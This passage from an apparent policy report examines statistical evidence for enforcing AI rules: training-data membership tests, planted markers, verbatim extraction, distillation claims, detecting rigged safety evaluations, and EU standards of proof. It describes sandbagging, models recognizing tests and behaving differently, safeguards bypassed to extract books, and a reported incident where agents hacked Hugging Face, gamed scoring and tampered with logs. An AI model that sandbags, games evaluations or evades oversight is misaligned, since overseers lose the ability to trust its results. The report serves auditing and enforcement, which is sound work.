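| Fine-tuning data, GPT-2 | 66.3% | 66 | 58% |

The first five rows come from Banaei and colleagues. The rows for repeated exposure are rough because each rests on only about 100 pairs. The last row comes from *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), which concerns fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller dataset. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the paper's test detected only 14% of training texts, but a text it flagged would have a 74% probability of having been used in training.

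A document's effect also depends on when it is added during training. Documents that Banaei and colleagues inserted early in the stage had lost at least 79% of their peak effect by the end of it. The later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot left 89% of the average effect.

### The missing comparison group

These researchers knew exactly which texts had gone into training, but an outsider testing a commercial model does not. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that the outsider therefore cannot know the test's false positive rate, which is the chance that it would flag a text if the developer had trained the same model without that text. Measuring this rate would require training such models, and an outsider has neither the rest of the data nor the money.

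Auditors usually estimate the test's false positive rate by running it on other texts that they know the developer did not use and counting the false alarms. This measures how one model treats many texts, but the accusation depends on how models trained without one particular text would treat it. Zhang and colleagues imagine a passage that half of such models would predict well, purely by the luck of training, and comparison texts that none of them would. The auditor would measure a false positive rate of zero, while the true rate for that passage is 50%.

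The comparison texts also tend to differ from the suspect ones, because the easiest way to find texts that a developer cannot have used is to take those published after it stopped collecting data. Suppose a newspaper compares its articles from 2019 with its articles from this year. A model trained in 2024 will probably predict the older articles better even if its developer never used them, because other sources covered the same events. The test would then appear to show that the developer used the articles, when it had detected only their date. Banaei and colleagues cite earlier research in which classifiers that did not use the model at all beat the best reported membership tests on several published benchmarks.

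Shi and colleagues reran their tests on unmatched texts to measure how much the mismatch affected the results. Scores changed by up to 42 percentage points. On a collection of mathematical web pages, the mismatch raised one test's score by 29 points and lowered another's by 31, so an auditor can't correct for it by adjusting every score by the same amount.

More closely matched comparison texts help only up to a point. An auditor can compare texts from just before and just after the date when data collection ended, but this covers only a few weeks of material, and the developer may have collected that source much earlier. An author can compare a published book with unpublished drafts, but a model can pick up details of the published version from other texts. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and might equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model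 trained only on Wikipedia would still assign a higher probability to the Harry Potter version, because so many people have written about Harry Potter.

Banaei and colleagues found a similar effect in their experiment. Most of the text they inserted came from scientific papers, and the probability of each token in papers they had not inserted rose by about 4%. Training on a particular paper added only about another 2%. An auditor who ignored the general rise could easily mistake a model trained on similar papers for one trained on the papers in question.

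The argument is weaker when a regulator can order a developer to train a comparison model. In the OLMo experiment, a comparison model trained on the same data in a different order worked almost as well as the near-identical one. But a developer able to repeat its training must still have the data, and the regulator could search that data for the suspect text. Regulators have the most reason to use a membership test when the records are missing, but nobody can establish the test's error rate without those records.

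### Planted markers

A dataset's owner can avoid the problem by preparing the comparison group in advance. Before publishing the documents, the owner generates 1,000 random strings of characters, picks one at random to hide in them, and keeps the other 999 secret. Once the model is available, an auditor measures its loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them by loss.

If the developer never used the documents, nothing distinguishes the chosen marker from the other candidates, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. More generally, Zhang and colleagues prove that a model not trained on the documents has at most a *k*/*N* chance of placing the marker among the top *k* of *N* candidates. The proof requires no knowledge of the model or its training data, but the choice must be truly random and the marker so meaningless that nobody will write about it. The owner should also deposit the choice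 with a third party before publication. Otherwise, a dishonest owner could wait for the ranking and then claim to have chosen whichever candidate came first.

The probability of a violation also depends on the test's power and the base rate of violations. If the marker ranks first for half of the developers who used the documents, the likelihood ratio is 500, and a 2% base rate gives a probability of 91%. If it ranks first for only 5% of them, the probability at the same base rate is about 50%.

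The main practical weakness of markers is low statistical power. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) tested random sequences and also swapped ordinary letters for lookalike characters. To test detection in a large model, they looked for random-looking codes already in the training data of BLOOM-176B, and could reliably detect those that occurred at least 90 times. A newspaper could repeat a marker across thousands of pages, but the author of a single essay could not. A developer can also delete strings that look like gibberish, and markers can't help with data that the owner has already published without them.

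*Behavioral Canaries* (2026) adapts the idea to private documents that an AI system may consult but whose owner has not agreed to their use in training. The auditor plants a trigger in some documents and later checks whether the trigger makes the model more likely to produce a distinctive response. *Behavioral Canaries* treats a positive result as statistical evidence of influence, not definitive proof that the developer misused any one document.

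### Testing a whole dataset

Enforcers will often care more about a whole collection, such as a pirate library, than about any single text. Dataset inference tests the collection by combining many weak signals into one result. The auditor computes several membership scores for each text in the suspect collection and in a comparison collection that the developer did not use (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026, *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*). The auditor uses half of the texts to learn how best to combine the scores, then tests on the other half whether the suspect texts score higher than the comparison texts by more than chance would explain.

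This works far better than testing documents one by one if the comparison texts are good. Banaei and colleagues needed 13 of their matched pairs for 80% power at a 5% false positive rate. By the same formula, a little over 30 pairs would give 80% power at a 0.1% rate. At the 2% base rate, a positive result would then imply a 94% probability that the data was used. When the comparison was an older published version of the model, even the 5% test needed 87 pairs.

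But *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) points out that owners rarely set aside matching texts for this purpose, and that slight differences between the two sets of texts produce false positives. A larger sample does not help, because it makes a spurious difference look more certain. The paper proposes generating artificial comparison texts. When Zarzecki and colleagues tried this method on collections of about 2,000 texts, it usually failed to detect training that had taken place.

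Zarzecki and colleagues tested three methods on 25 models and got the right answer in only 201 of 335 checks. The original method worked when the comparison texts came from the same source, but gave false positives when they differed. They conclude that statistical detection can't yet replace open records of where training data came from. In two trials reported in *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025), a different method wrongly flagged 2 of 20 innocent models in one and 3 of 20 in the other, and a rival method's false positive rate was near 30% on some datasets.

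The usual threshold for dataset inference is also too lenient for imposing penalties. Researchers commonly report a detection when the p-value is below 0.1. If 2% of the cases tested were violations, a positive result at that threshold would mean at most a 17% probability of a violation, even with perfect comparison texts.

### Verbatim extraction

The most persuasive evidence from a model is output that reproduces a long passage of the suspect text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four commercial models the opening words of a book and asked them to continue. Counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, they recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4% from GPT-4.1. They had to get past safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1, but not in the other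 two.

When a model reproduces a long passage word for word, no comparison group is needed because coincidence is so unlikely. If a model could correctly predict each next word of a novel it had never been trained on half the time, its chance of predicting 100 words in a row would be 0.5¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰.

If a passage is predictable, a model's ability to complete it verbatim does not show that the model was trained on it. A model that could guess each word with 99% accuracy would complete a 100-word passage 37% of the time. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives examples such as a run of calendar dates and a numbered list of US presidents. An enforcer should therefore rely on long, distinctive passages and disregard boilerplate.

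Failure to extract a text from a model is very weak evidence that the developer did not train on it. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 200 books on 14 models and found that most models had not memorized most of the books, although Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few entirely. As a test of whether a developer used a book, extraction has a very low false positive rate but low power.

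Extracting a passage of a book from a model proves that the passage was in the training data, but not how it got there. The developer may have bought the book, downloaded it from a pirate library, collected quotations from other websites, or trained on the output of another model that had memorized it. If the rule forbids using a particular pirate library, extracting a novel does not show that the developer used that library's copy. Membership tests and dataset inference have the same limitation. A planted marker can narrow down the source if the owner puts a different one in each copy, though someone else may have passed the marked copy on to the developer.

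### What has decided the copyright cases

In the United States, copyright holders have relied more on discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), the company's records showed that it had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. The judge ruled that training on books was fair use, a defence to copyright infringement, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Discovery also revealed downloads from pirate libraries in *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), where Meta won on fair use. Ahmed and colleagues note that the plaintiffs in both cases failed to show that they could extract substantial parts of their books from the companies' models. The plaintiffs didn't need to do so to prove that the companies had used the books.

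German courts have given more weight to extraction. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, brought by a German music rights society, the court held that both the extracted text and the memorized text inside the model could be infringing copies. That ruling was under appeal at the start of 2026. In July 2026, a Munich court also ruled for GEMA against the music generator Suno and held the company liable for damages (Rath, 2026, *Klage der Gema*).

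In the Suno case, which involved six songs, the German court reasoned that the model must contain copies because users could get the songs back out, according to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026). The court also found that Suno had bypassed download restrictions to take the songs from YouTube, so it did not infer unlawful access from the model's output alone. The ruling contradicts one in a case brought by the picture agency Getty, in which a British court did not treat a trained model as containing copies. Courts can accept similar technical evidence and still disagree about whether it amounts to a violation.

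### Accusations of distillation

Distillation means training a model on another model's output. Companies that accuse rivals of distilling their models without permission have so far relied mainly on customer records. *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude* (Rowe, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in June. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, an industry expert replied that distillation is common practice and that the accusations are meant to hold China back.

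US officials alleged in July that Moonshot had distilled an American model to build Kimi K3, but researchers objected that there was no evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). US agencies named six Chinese companies in a September advisory, and OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation later that month (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, the disclosures do not measure how large a part distillation plays in China's AI industry.

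Account records can show that someone collected a lot of a model's output. To prove a breach, an enforcer must also link the accounts to the company, show that the company trained on the output, and show that this training produced the model in question. If the enforcer is 90% sure of each of these three steps, given the one before, it can be only 73% sure of the whole accusation. The surveyed judges put the threshold for clear and convincing evidence at roughly that level. Similar phrasing in the company's model and the model it allegedly copied adds less support than it seems to, because the public web contains plenty of chatbot output that any developer might have collected.

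A provider can obtain stronger evidence by watermarking its model's output. A secret random key divides the vocabulary into two lists, and the model uses words from one list slightly more often. Readers are unlikely to notice, but a rival model trained on enough of this output will do the same, which an auditor can detect by counting words. Zhang and colleagues report that this can work even if only 5% of the training text is watermarked. Because the key is random, the auditor can calculate the false positive rate, as with a planted marker. If the provider uses a separate key for the suspect accounts, it is also hard to attribute a match to text that ordinary customers posted online.

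## Evidence that a safety evaluation was tampered with

A dishonest developer wants a low score on safety evaluations that measure dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking, and a high score on those that measure safe behavior, such as refusing harmful requests. The developer can distort the result by training the model on the test questions, reporting only the best of many runs, submitting a different model from the one it releases, or deliberately making the model underperform. Each of these methods leaves a statistical trace that honest conduct can also leave.

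| Act | Statistical trace | Innocent cause of the same trace |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the test questions | Better results on the published questions than on new ones, or signs of having memorized their order | The questions were on web pages that the developer collected |
| Reporting only the best run | Repeat tests give worse results than the reported one | Luck in a single honest run |
| Submitting a different model | The released model's answers differ statistically from the tested model's | Different settings or a routine update |
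| Underperforming on purpose | The score jumps after a little extra training | The model learned something new, or an attempt to remove dangerous knowledge only hid it |

### Training on the test questions

Training a model on a test's questions can greatly raise its score. In *DyePack*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat once on a set of multiple-choice questions, and its accuracy on them rose from 16.1% to 47.5%. Training on a published safety test could produce a model that refuses the harmful requests in the test but complies with similar requests worded differently.

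The methods for detecting prohibited training data also work on test questions, but they have the same weaknesses. For example, Zarzecki and colleagues found that dataset inference wrongly flagged OLMo 2 for training on parts of two well-known benchmarks, MMLU and DROP.

A benchmark has one feature that most texts lack, which is that its publisher releases the questions in a fixed but often arbitrary order. A model that has never seen the file should find that order no more probable than any other. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, built a permutation test on this idea. The auditor joins the questions into one long text in their published order and records the probability that the model assigns to it. The auditor then shuffles the questions *m* times and counts the number of shuffles, *k*, that the model finds more probable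 than the published order. The p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (m + 1)

If none of 99 shuffles scores higher than the published order, the p-value is 0.01. As with a planted marker, the auditor knows the false positive rate without knowing anything about the training data. But a p-value of one in a billion would take about a billion shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore added a faster version, which divides the list into about 50 blocks. In each block, it compares the published order's score with the average score of the shuffled orders. It then tests whether the average difference across blocks is further above zero than chance would explain.

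To see what the test could detect, the researchers trained a small model on data that included ten sets of test questions, each appearing 1 to 100 times. For the seven sets that appeared at least ten times, the faster version of the test gave p-values of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or less. It detected none of the three sets that appeared only once, and further trials put the detection threshold at about four copies. The researchers then tested four public models of the time and found little sign of contamination. The most suspicious result was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral-7B on one benchmark, but across the roughly 30 tests they ran, chance alone would produce at least one value that low about 3% of the time.

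When *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the same test to slightly newer models and different benchmarks, the test flagged every model but one. Those models may really have been contaminated, but the test's guarantee fails if the published order is not arbitrary, for example because the questions are numbered or grouped by topic. Oren and colleagues had to drop 14 of MMLU's 57 files because the test flagged models that could not have been trained on them. The test also assumes that the file entered the training data by accident and unchanged, so it is less suited to catching a developer who trained on the questions deliberately.

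Test makers can get much stronger evidence by preparing for it. Cheng and colleagues mix in extra questions that contain a trigger phrase and are marked with a randomly chosen answer. A model that never trained on the file will match each random answer with a probability of one in ten if there are ten options. With eight different triggers, the chance that it matches at least seven is

8 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9 + 0.1⁸ ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁷

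In their experiment, all five contaminated models matched at least seven of the eight triggers, and none of the clean ones matched more than one. At a base rate of 2%, seven matches would raise the probability of contamination above 99.99%. A single trigger is not nearly enough, since two of the five clean models matched it by luck. The contaminated models had trained directly on the test file, so the method would probably catch fewer developers whose training data contained the questions among billions of other texts. Like planted markers, the method can't help with questions that are already public.

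A test that finds nothing is hard to interpret unless the auditor knows its power. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for the number of questions an auditor needs for 80% power at a 5% false positive rate:

number of questions ≈ (2.49 / (share of questions seen × strength of signal))²

The strength of the signal is the number of standard deviations by which having seen a question shifts its score. If this is 0.5 and the developer trained on every question, 25 questions are enough. If the developer trained on a tenth of them, the auditor needs about 2,500. With 200 questions, the test would reliably detect contamination only if the developer had trained on at least 35% of them. The formula is a rough guide, and Shihab and colleagues found its sample sizes unreliable in all nine of their direct trials, so they recommend simulating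 the planned test instead. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, suggests that an audit record how the auditor calibrated the test and checked it for false positives, and how long the benchmark had been out when data collection ended.

None of these methods can show why the questions were in the training data. Benchmarks circulate widely on the web, and Cheng and colleagues think accidental contamination is more common than deliberate cheating.

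### Reporting only the best run

Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models, and it ranks models by how often they win. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing Llama 4. The study's lead researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the site, but they counted the versions directly by collecting thousands of comparisons and asking the unnamed models who had trained them.

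To measure the effect of luck, they entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. A company that enters several versions and keeps the best score benefits from this luck even if the versions are equally good. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average gain is

expected best score − true score = c × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of a single score and c depends on the number of runs. The margins of error for the two identical copies imply a σ of about 11 points. The last column of the table applies the same idea to a hypothetical safety test that allows a model to give harmful answers to at most 6% of prompts. The model's true rate is 10%, and each run uses 200 new prompts.

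| Number of runs | c | Average gain on Chatbot Arena (points) | Chance that the unsafe model passes at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 6% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 | 15% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 28% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 21 | 48% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 80% |

For 27 identical versions, the formula gives an average gain of about 22 points. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but they report its result inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another, so the formula is more reliable. If the versions differ in quality, part of the gain is deserved. When true quality varies as much as luck does, the best of 27 scores about 31 points above the average, and about half of that is deserved.

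Chatbot Arena replied that it publishes only the score of the version the company releases. The bias remains, because a company can use the scores to choose which version to release.

An outsider can detect selective reporting only by repeating the test and getting a worse result, but this also happens with honest developers who were lucky. Suppose a regulator could measure a model's true score perfectly, and flagged any reported score so high that an honest single run would reach it only 5% of the time. The regulator would catch 64% of developers who reported the best of 20 runs (1 − 0.95²⁰). If 2% of developers did this and the rest reported a single run, only 21% of those flagged would have reported selectively. A complete list of runs would show which ones had. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena publish every score and limit how many versions a company can test privately.

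### Submitting a different model

Llama 4 also led to a dispute about substitution. Its Maverick version reached second place on Chatbot Arena, but the version on the site was not the one Meta had released. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, Meta disclosed in fine print that it had entered an "experimental chat version" optimized for conversation. LMArena, which runs the site, changed its rules and said that Meta should have made this clearer.

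Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* gives grounds for an innocent reading despite its title, noting that the rules did not expressly forbid customized versions and that Meta had labelled the entry "experimental". Stronger evidence of manipulation came later from Yann LeCun, then Meta's departing chief AI scientist. The Decoder reports that he admitted the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that "Results were fudged a little bit". The fact of the substitution and the best evidence of its purpose both came from Meta's side, not from a statistical test.

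Statistical tests for substitution exist. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares answers from the online service with answers from a reference copy of the model to see whether they could come from the same source. A difference is hard to interpret because companies that run the right model also change its answers, for example by adding hidden instructions or adjusting how random the answers are. A company may also use the wrong model by mistake, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) notes.

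*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that allows for these differences. The auditor first measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from the promised model. Honest settings tend to shift this measure for all the answers together, so the auditor corrects for a general shift and then counts the answers that are still very surprising. The test flags the service if there are more of these than honest settings would produce. On 26 services believed to be honest, the false positive rate never exceeded 6.9%.

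How strongly a flag indicated substitution depended heavily on the model. In trials with typical user requests, where a cheaper model wrote a tenth of the answers, the test caught every substitution for the model Gemma but had a false positive rate of up to 6.9%. For Qwen, it caught 69% of substitutions, with a false positive rate of at most 0.2%. If substitution occurred in 2% of cases, a flag would mean at least a 23% probability of substitution for Gemma and 88% for Qwen. The test caught none of the Qwen substitutions when the same substitute model ran on a different company's servers.

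The test requires a working copy of the promised model. A safety evaluator must therefore keep the model it tested, or at least have access to it, to compare it with the one the developer releases.

### Underperforming on purpose

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that the UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran to measure how well outside auditors could detect it. One team prepared five models, training two to underperform on certain tests and giving the three honest ones odd habits that might look suspicious. A second team had 160 hours of working time to find the underperformers.

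The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two underperformers and wrongly flagged all three honest models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, which is still slightly worse than guessing. Taylor and colleagues caution that five models are too few to give reliable error rates. The contest also used models trained to deceive auditors, and accidental underperformance may be easier to find.

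Extra training was the most useful method. After training on a single correct answer, both underperformers performed at their full ability. But some honest models also improved, so a jump in the score doesn't prove that anyone had suppressed it. A regulator that only wants to know how dangerous a model is can still use this method, but to penalize the developer, it would need to rule out ordinary learning as the cause of the improvement.

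Later tests have done better in some conditions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) describes a test that flags patterns of answers that are unusual among 171 genuine models, with a 10% false positive rate. The test flagged 10 of 11 runs with one kind of deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, but only 2 of 11 with another. If 2% of tested models were sandbagging, a flagged model would have only a 16% probability of sandbagging, even at the higher detection rate.

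Asking a model whether it is sandbagging is not a reliable way to find out. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 questions about sandbagging to models that had not been trained to sandbag. Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed on three of the questions and a smaller Llama model on six, although three other models made no false confessions.

Forensic psychologists have a test for people who fake memory loss. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who knows nothing should get about 25 right. The chance of getting 15 or fewer by guessing is about 1%, so a score that low suggests the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this test on small language models instructed to underperform. The models favored certain positions in the list of options instead of avoiding the correct answers, so the test did not expose them.

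A developer's own safety work can also make a model underperform by accident. Taylor and colleagues note that a developer may try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model but only hide it, or may train the model not to refuse questions but leave it answering them badly.

### When the model recognizes the test

All of this evidence concerns the model's behavior, but the penalty falls on the developer. Models can increasingly tell when they are being tested, so a model may behave well in evaluations and badly in use without anyone at the company intending it. That difference in behavior is therefore weaker evidence of tampering by the developer than it used to be.

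*EvalDetectBench* (2026) had 12 models judge whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the four open-source models would rank the test transcript as more test-like about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), citing a 2026 Anthropic document, reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model so often said that it was being tested.

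Suppose a regulator puts the probability that a developer tampered with a safety evaluation at 2%, then finds a large gap between the model's behavior in tests and in use. If 90% of dishonest developers' models show such a gap and 2% of honest developers' models do, the probability of tampering rises to 48%. If 30% of honest developers' models show it because the models recognize tests, the probability rises to only 6%. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the gap becomes weaker evidence of tampering as test recognition becomes more common.

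Safety training done in good faith may even create a gap between how a model behaves in tests and how it behaves in use. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), OpenAI and Apollo Research found that training models not to scheme reduced their covert misbehavior but also made them more aware of their situation. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognizing that they were being tested.

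Developers have begun to publish relevant measurements. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model Beam mentions being tested during safety evaluations with how often it does so in ordinary use. The rates were similar except in jailbreak tests, which try to talk a model out of its safeguards. In those tests, Beam sometimes pointed out the attempt. Similar rates are reassuring, but this measure can't detect a model that recognizes a test without mentioning it.

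The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes two reasons a model may recognize that it is being tested. If the task itself seems like a test, the model will probably behave the same way when a real user sets that task, so the evaluation still predicts its behavior. If the model recognizes the test because the environment is artificial, the results may not apply to real use. A regulator could make the environment more realistic and check whether the model still behaves differently in tests than in real use. This would show what triggers the behavior, but the regulator would still need training data, instructions or staff messages to show that the developer had planned it. A developer that knows about the difference and reports only the good result has misled the regulator whatever the cause, though the penalty may depend on whether the law requires intent or only negligence.

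In July 2026, agents at OpenAI did some of the tampering themselves. During an evaluation of their hacking skills, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, sent a small team to OpenAI to investigate. Greenblatt (2026), a member of the team, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents spent days trying to trick the scoring system and also tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI disclosed that agents later changed evaluation settings on the company's own computers.

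An inspector who found only altered settings and false scores would naturally have suspected OpenAI. Logs usually show who changed a setting, but in this case the agents also targeted the logs. By OpenAI's account, the break-in took place on July 11–13, and the company did not become suspicious until July 19. OpenAI may still be responsible for what its agents did, and California alleges in its suit over the incident that the company's safeguards were inadequate.

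### The Volkswagen emissions case

The closest precedent for a product that behaves differently under test is Volkswagen's diesel cars. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published measurements of three diesel cars on the road. Two Volkswagens emitted between 5 and 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, although both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so driving conditions alone probably did not explain the Volkswagens' excess emissions.

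The measurements were strong evidence of excess emissions but weaker evidence of fraud, because a faulty part could also have caused the excess. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and it recalled cars for a software fix. California's regulator tested repaired cars in 2015 and found that emissions were still too high. State and federal regulators then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models until it explained the high emissions. They could refuse approval without proving intent.

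In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its software detected laboratory emissions tests and fully activated the emission controls only during them. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to US criminal charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

After Volkswagen admitted what its software did, it could hardly claim an accident, because engineers had to write the code that recognized the emissions test. During training, an AI model can learn to recognize tests without anyone writing such code. A regulator could therefore prove that a model behaves differently when tested, and even find out what triggers the difference, without learning whether the developer intended it.

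## What standards of proof current law applies to AI developers

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws under which AI developers can be fined, but none of these laws specifies how sure the decision-maker must be before imposing a fine. Courts therefore apply the general rules of their own legal systems. An American or British court would normally ask whether a violation is more likely than not, while the EU's courts would probably require stronger proof.

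### Fines under the EU AI Act

Under the Act, the European Commission may fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Commission's *Article 101* page. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, and the maximum for any company with a turnover below €500 million is €15 million. The Commission can impose these fines for breaking the Act's rules on these models or for obstructing its inquiries.

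The Commission must also find that the provider acted "intentionally or negligently". In the case of the 5,000 chips, it would have to show that the run exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP and that the provider knew or should have known this. A provider that measured its compute carefully but still got it wrong would have a defence.

Negligence is easier to prove than a plan to deceive. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a data protection case, the EU's Court of Justice required intent or negligence for a fine but did not require proof that the company's management knew of the breach. If the Court reads the AI Act the same way, the Commission could fine a developer over a rigged safety evaluation without identifying the employee who rigged it. It could also fine a developer whose AI agents altered the results, if reasonable safeguards would have prevented this.

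*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out the procedure. It took effect on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The European Commission can demand documents or evaluate a model before it opens a case. An evaluation may include access to the model's weights (its parameters) and any other access the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also order the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' visits, so that the provider can't learn what they tested.

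Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. The provider can ask for more time, which it may need to repeat part of a training run or measure a test's false positive rate. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years.

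The provider can also see the Commission's file, although only its outside lawyers and experts may read the confidential parts. It cannot see internal documents of the Commission or its scientific panel. The regulation is unclear on whether these include the results of tests that the provider passed. If they do, a provider accused over one failed test might never learn that it passed nine others, which could be the best evidence in its favor.

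### The first requests for information

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. The AI Office, the department that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests and describes the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation.

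The questions concerned how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give to outside evaluators, and how they comply with copyright law. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data. Anyone can confirm this breach by looking for the summary, so the Commission began partly with violations that can be proved without statistics.

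Cornelißen reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) that the Commission would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a formal request. According to Seyfferth's *Laut Bloomberg* (2026), Bloomberg reported in early December that the Commission was preparing proceedings against both companies. A contested fine would give the EU's courts their first chance to decide what standard of proof Article 101 requires.

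The EU AI Act and its implementing regulation describe how much evidence is needed for steps milder than a fine. The scientific panel can alert the AI Office when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern". In an urgent case, it can keep a model off the market on a "prima facie finding" of a breach, meaning that the evidence points to one on first examination. For a fine, the text requires only that the Commission "finds" a breach.

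### What EU competition fines suggest

Competition law is the closest guide. The Commission has fined companies under it for decades, and the EU's courts have repeatedly reviewed the Commission's evidence. Those fines also require intent or negligence. In *Hüls* (1999), the Court of Justice held that the presumption of innocence applies to competition cases that can lead to fines.

*JFE Engineering* (2004), a case about a cartel of steel-tube makers, gives the fullest statement of the standard. The Commission must produce evidence precise and consistent enough to support a firm conviction that the infringement took place. If the judges still have doubts, the company wins. Not every piece of evidence has to meet this standard, because the court assesses the evidence as a whole. Competition law has special rules for inferring a secret agreement from companies' parallel conduct.

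EU courts have not expressed "firm conviction" as a percentage. The phrase resembles the American definition of proof beyond reasonable doubt, a standard the surveyed judges put at about 90%, but EU courts have not adopted the criminal standard for competition fines. Even so, a 55% probability would be hard to describe as a firm conviction.

Under this standard, the regulator's estimate of 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the 5,000 chips would not justify a fine. The developer could reply that its chips achieved only 23% utilization, and the doubt would count in its favor. An engineer's testimony that the company expected to exceed the threshold would strengthen the case considerably, because the court could weigh it together with the estimate, even if neither would be enough alone.

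The courts may not apply the competition standard to AI developers unchanged. Competition fines can reach 10% of turnover, more than three times the limit in Article 101 of the AI Act. The European Court of Human Rights also accepted in *Jussila v. Finland* (2006), a tax case, that criminal-law protections need not apply with full strictness to penalties outside the core of criminal law. But the presumption of innocence does not depend on the maximum fine, and a fine of hundreds of millions of euros is severe. The Commission would be wise to prepare its first cases to meet the competition standard.

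### Full review by a court

Under these procedures the Commission investigates the provider, brings the accusation and imposes the fine. In *Menarini v. Italy* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights considered when human rights law permits one body to do all three. Italy's competition authority had fined a maker of diabetes tests €6 million for fixing prices and dividing the market. The Court treated the fine as criminal because it was meant to punish and deter. It still allowed an administrative body to impose the fine, as long as a court could afterwards examine every question of fact and law and overturn the decision. The company lost because Italy's courts had carried out such a review.

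Article 101 gives the Court of Justice "unlimited jurisdiction" over the amount of a fine, so it can cancel, reduce or increase it. When the judges review whether a breach took place, they check the legality of the Commission's decision. In *KME* (2011), the Court of Justice ruled that judges may not use the Commission's discretion as a reason to avoid an in-depth review of the law and the facts.

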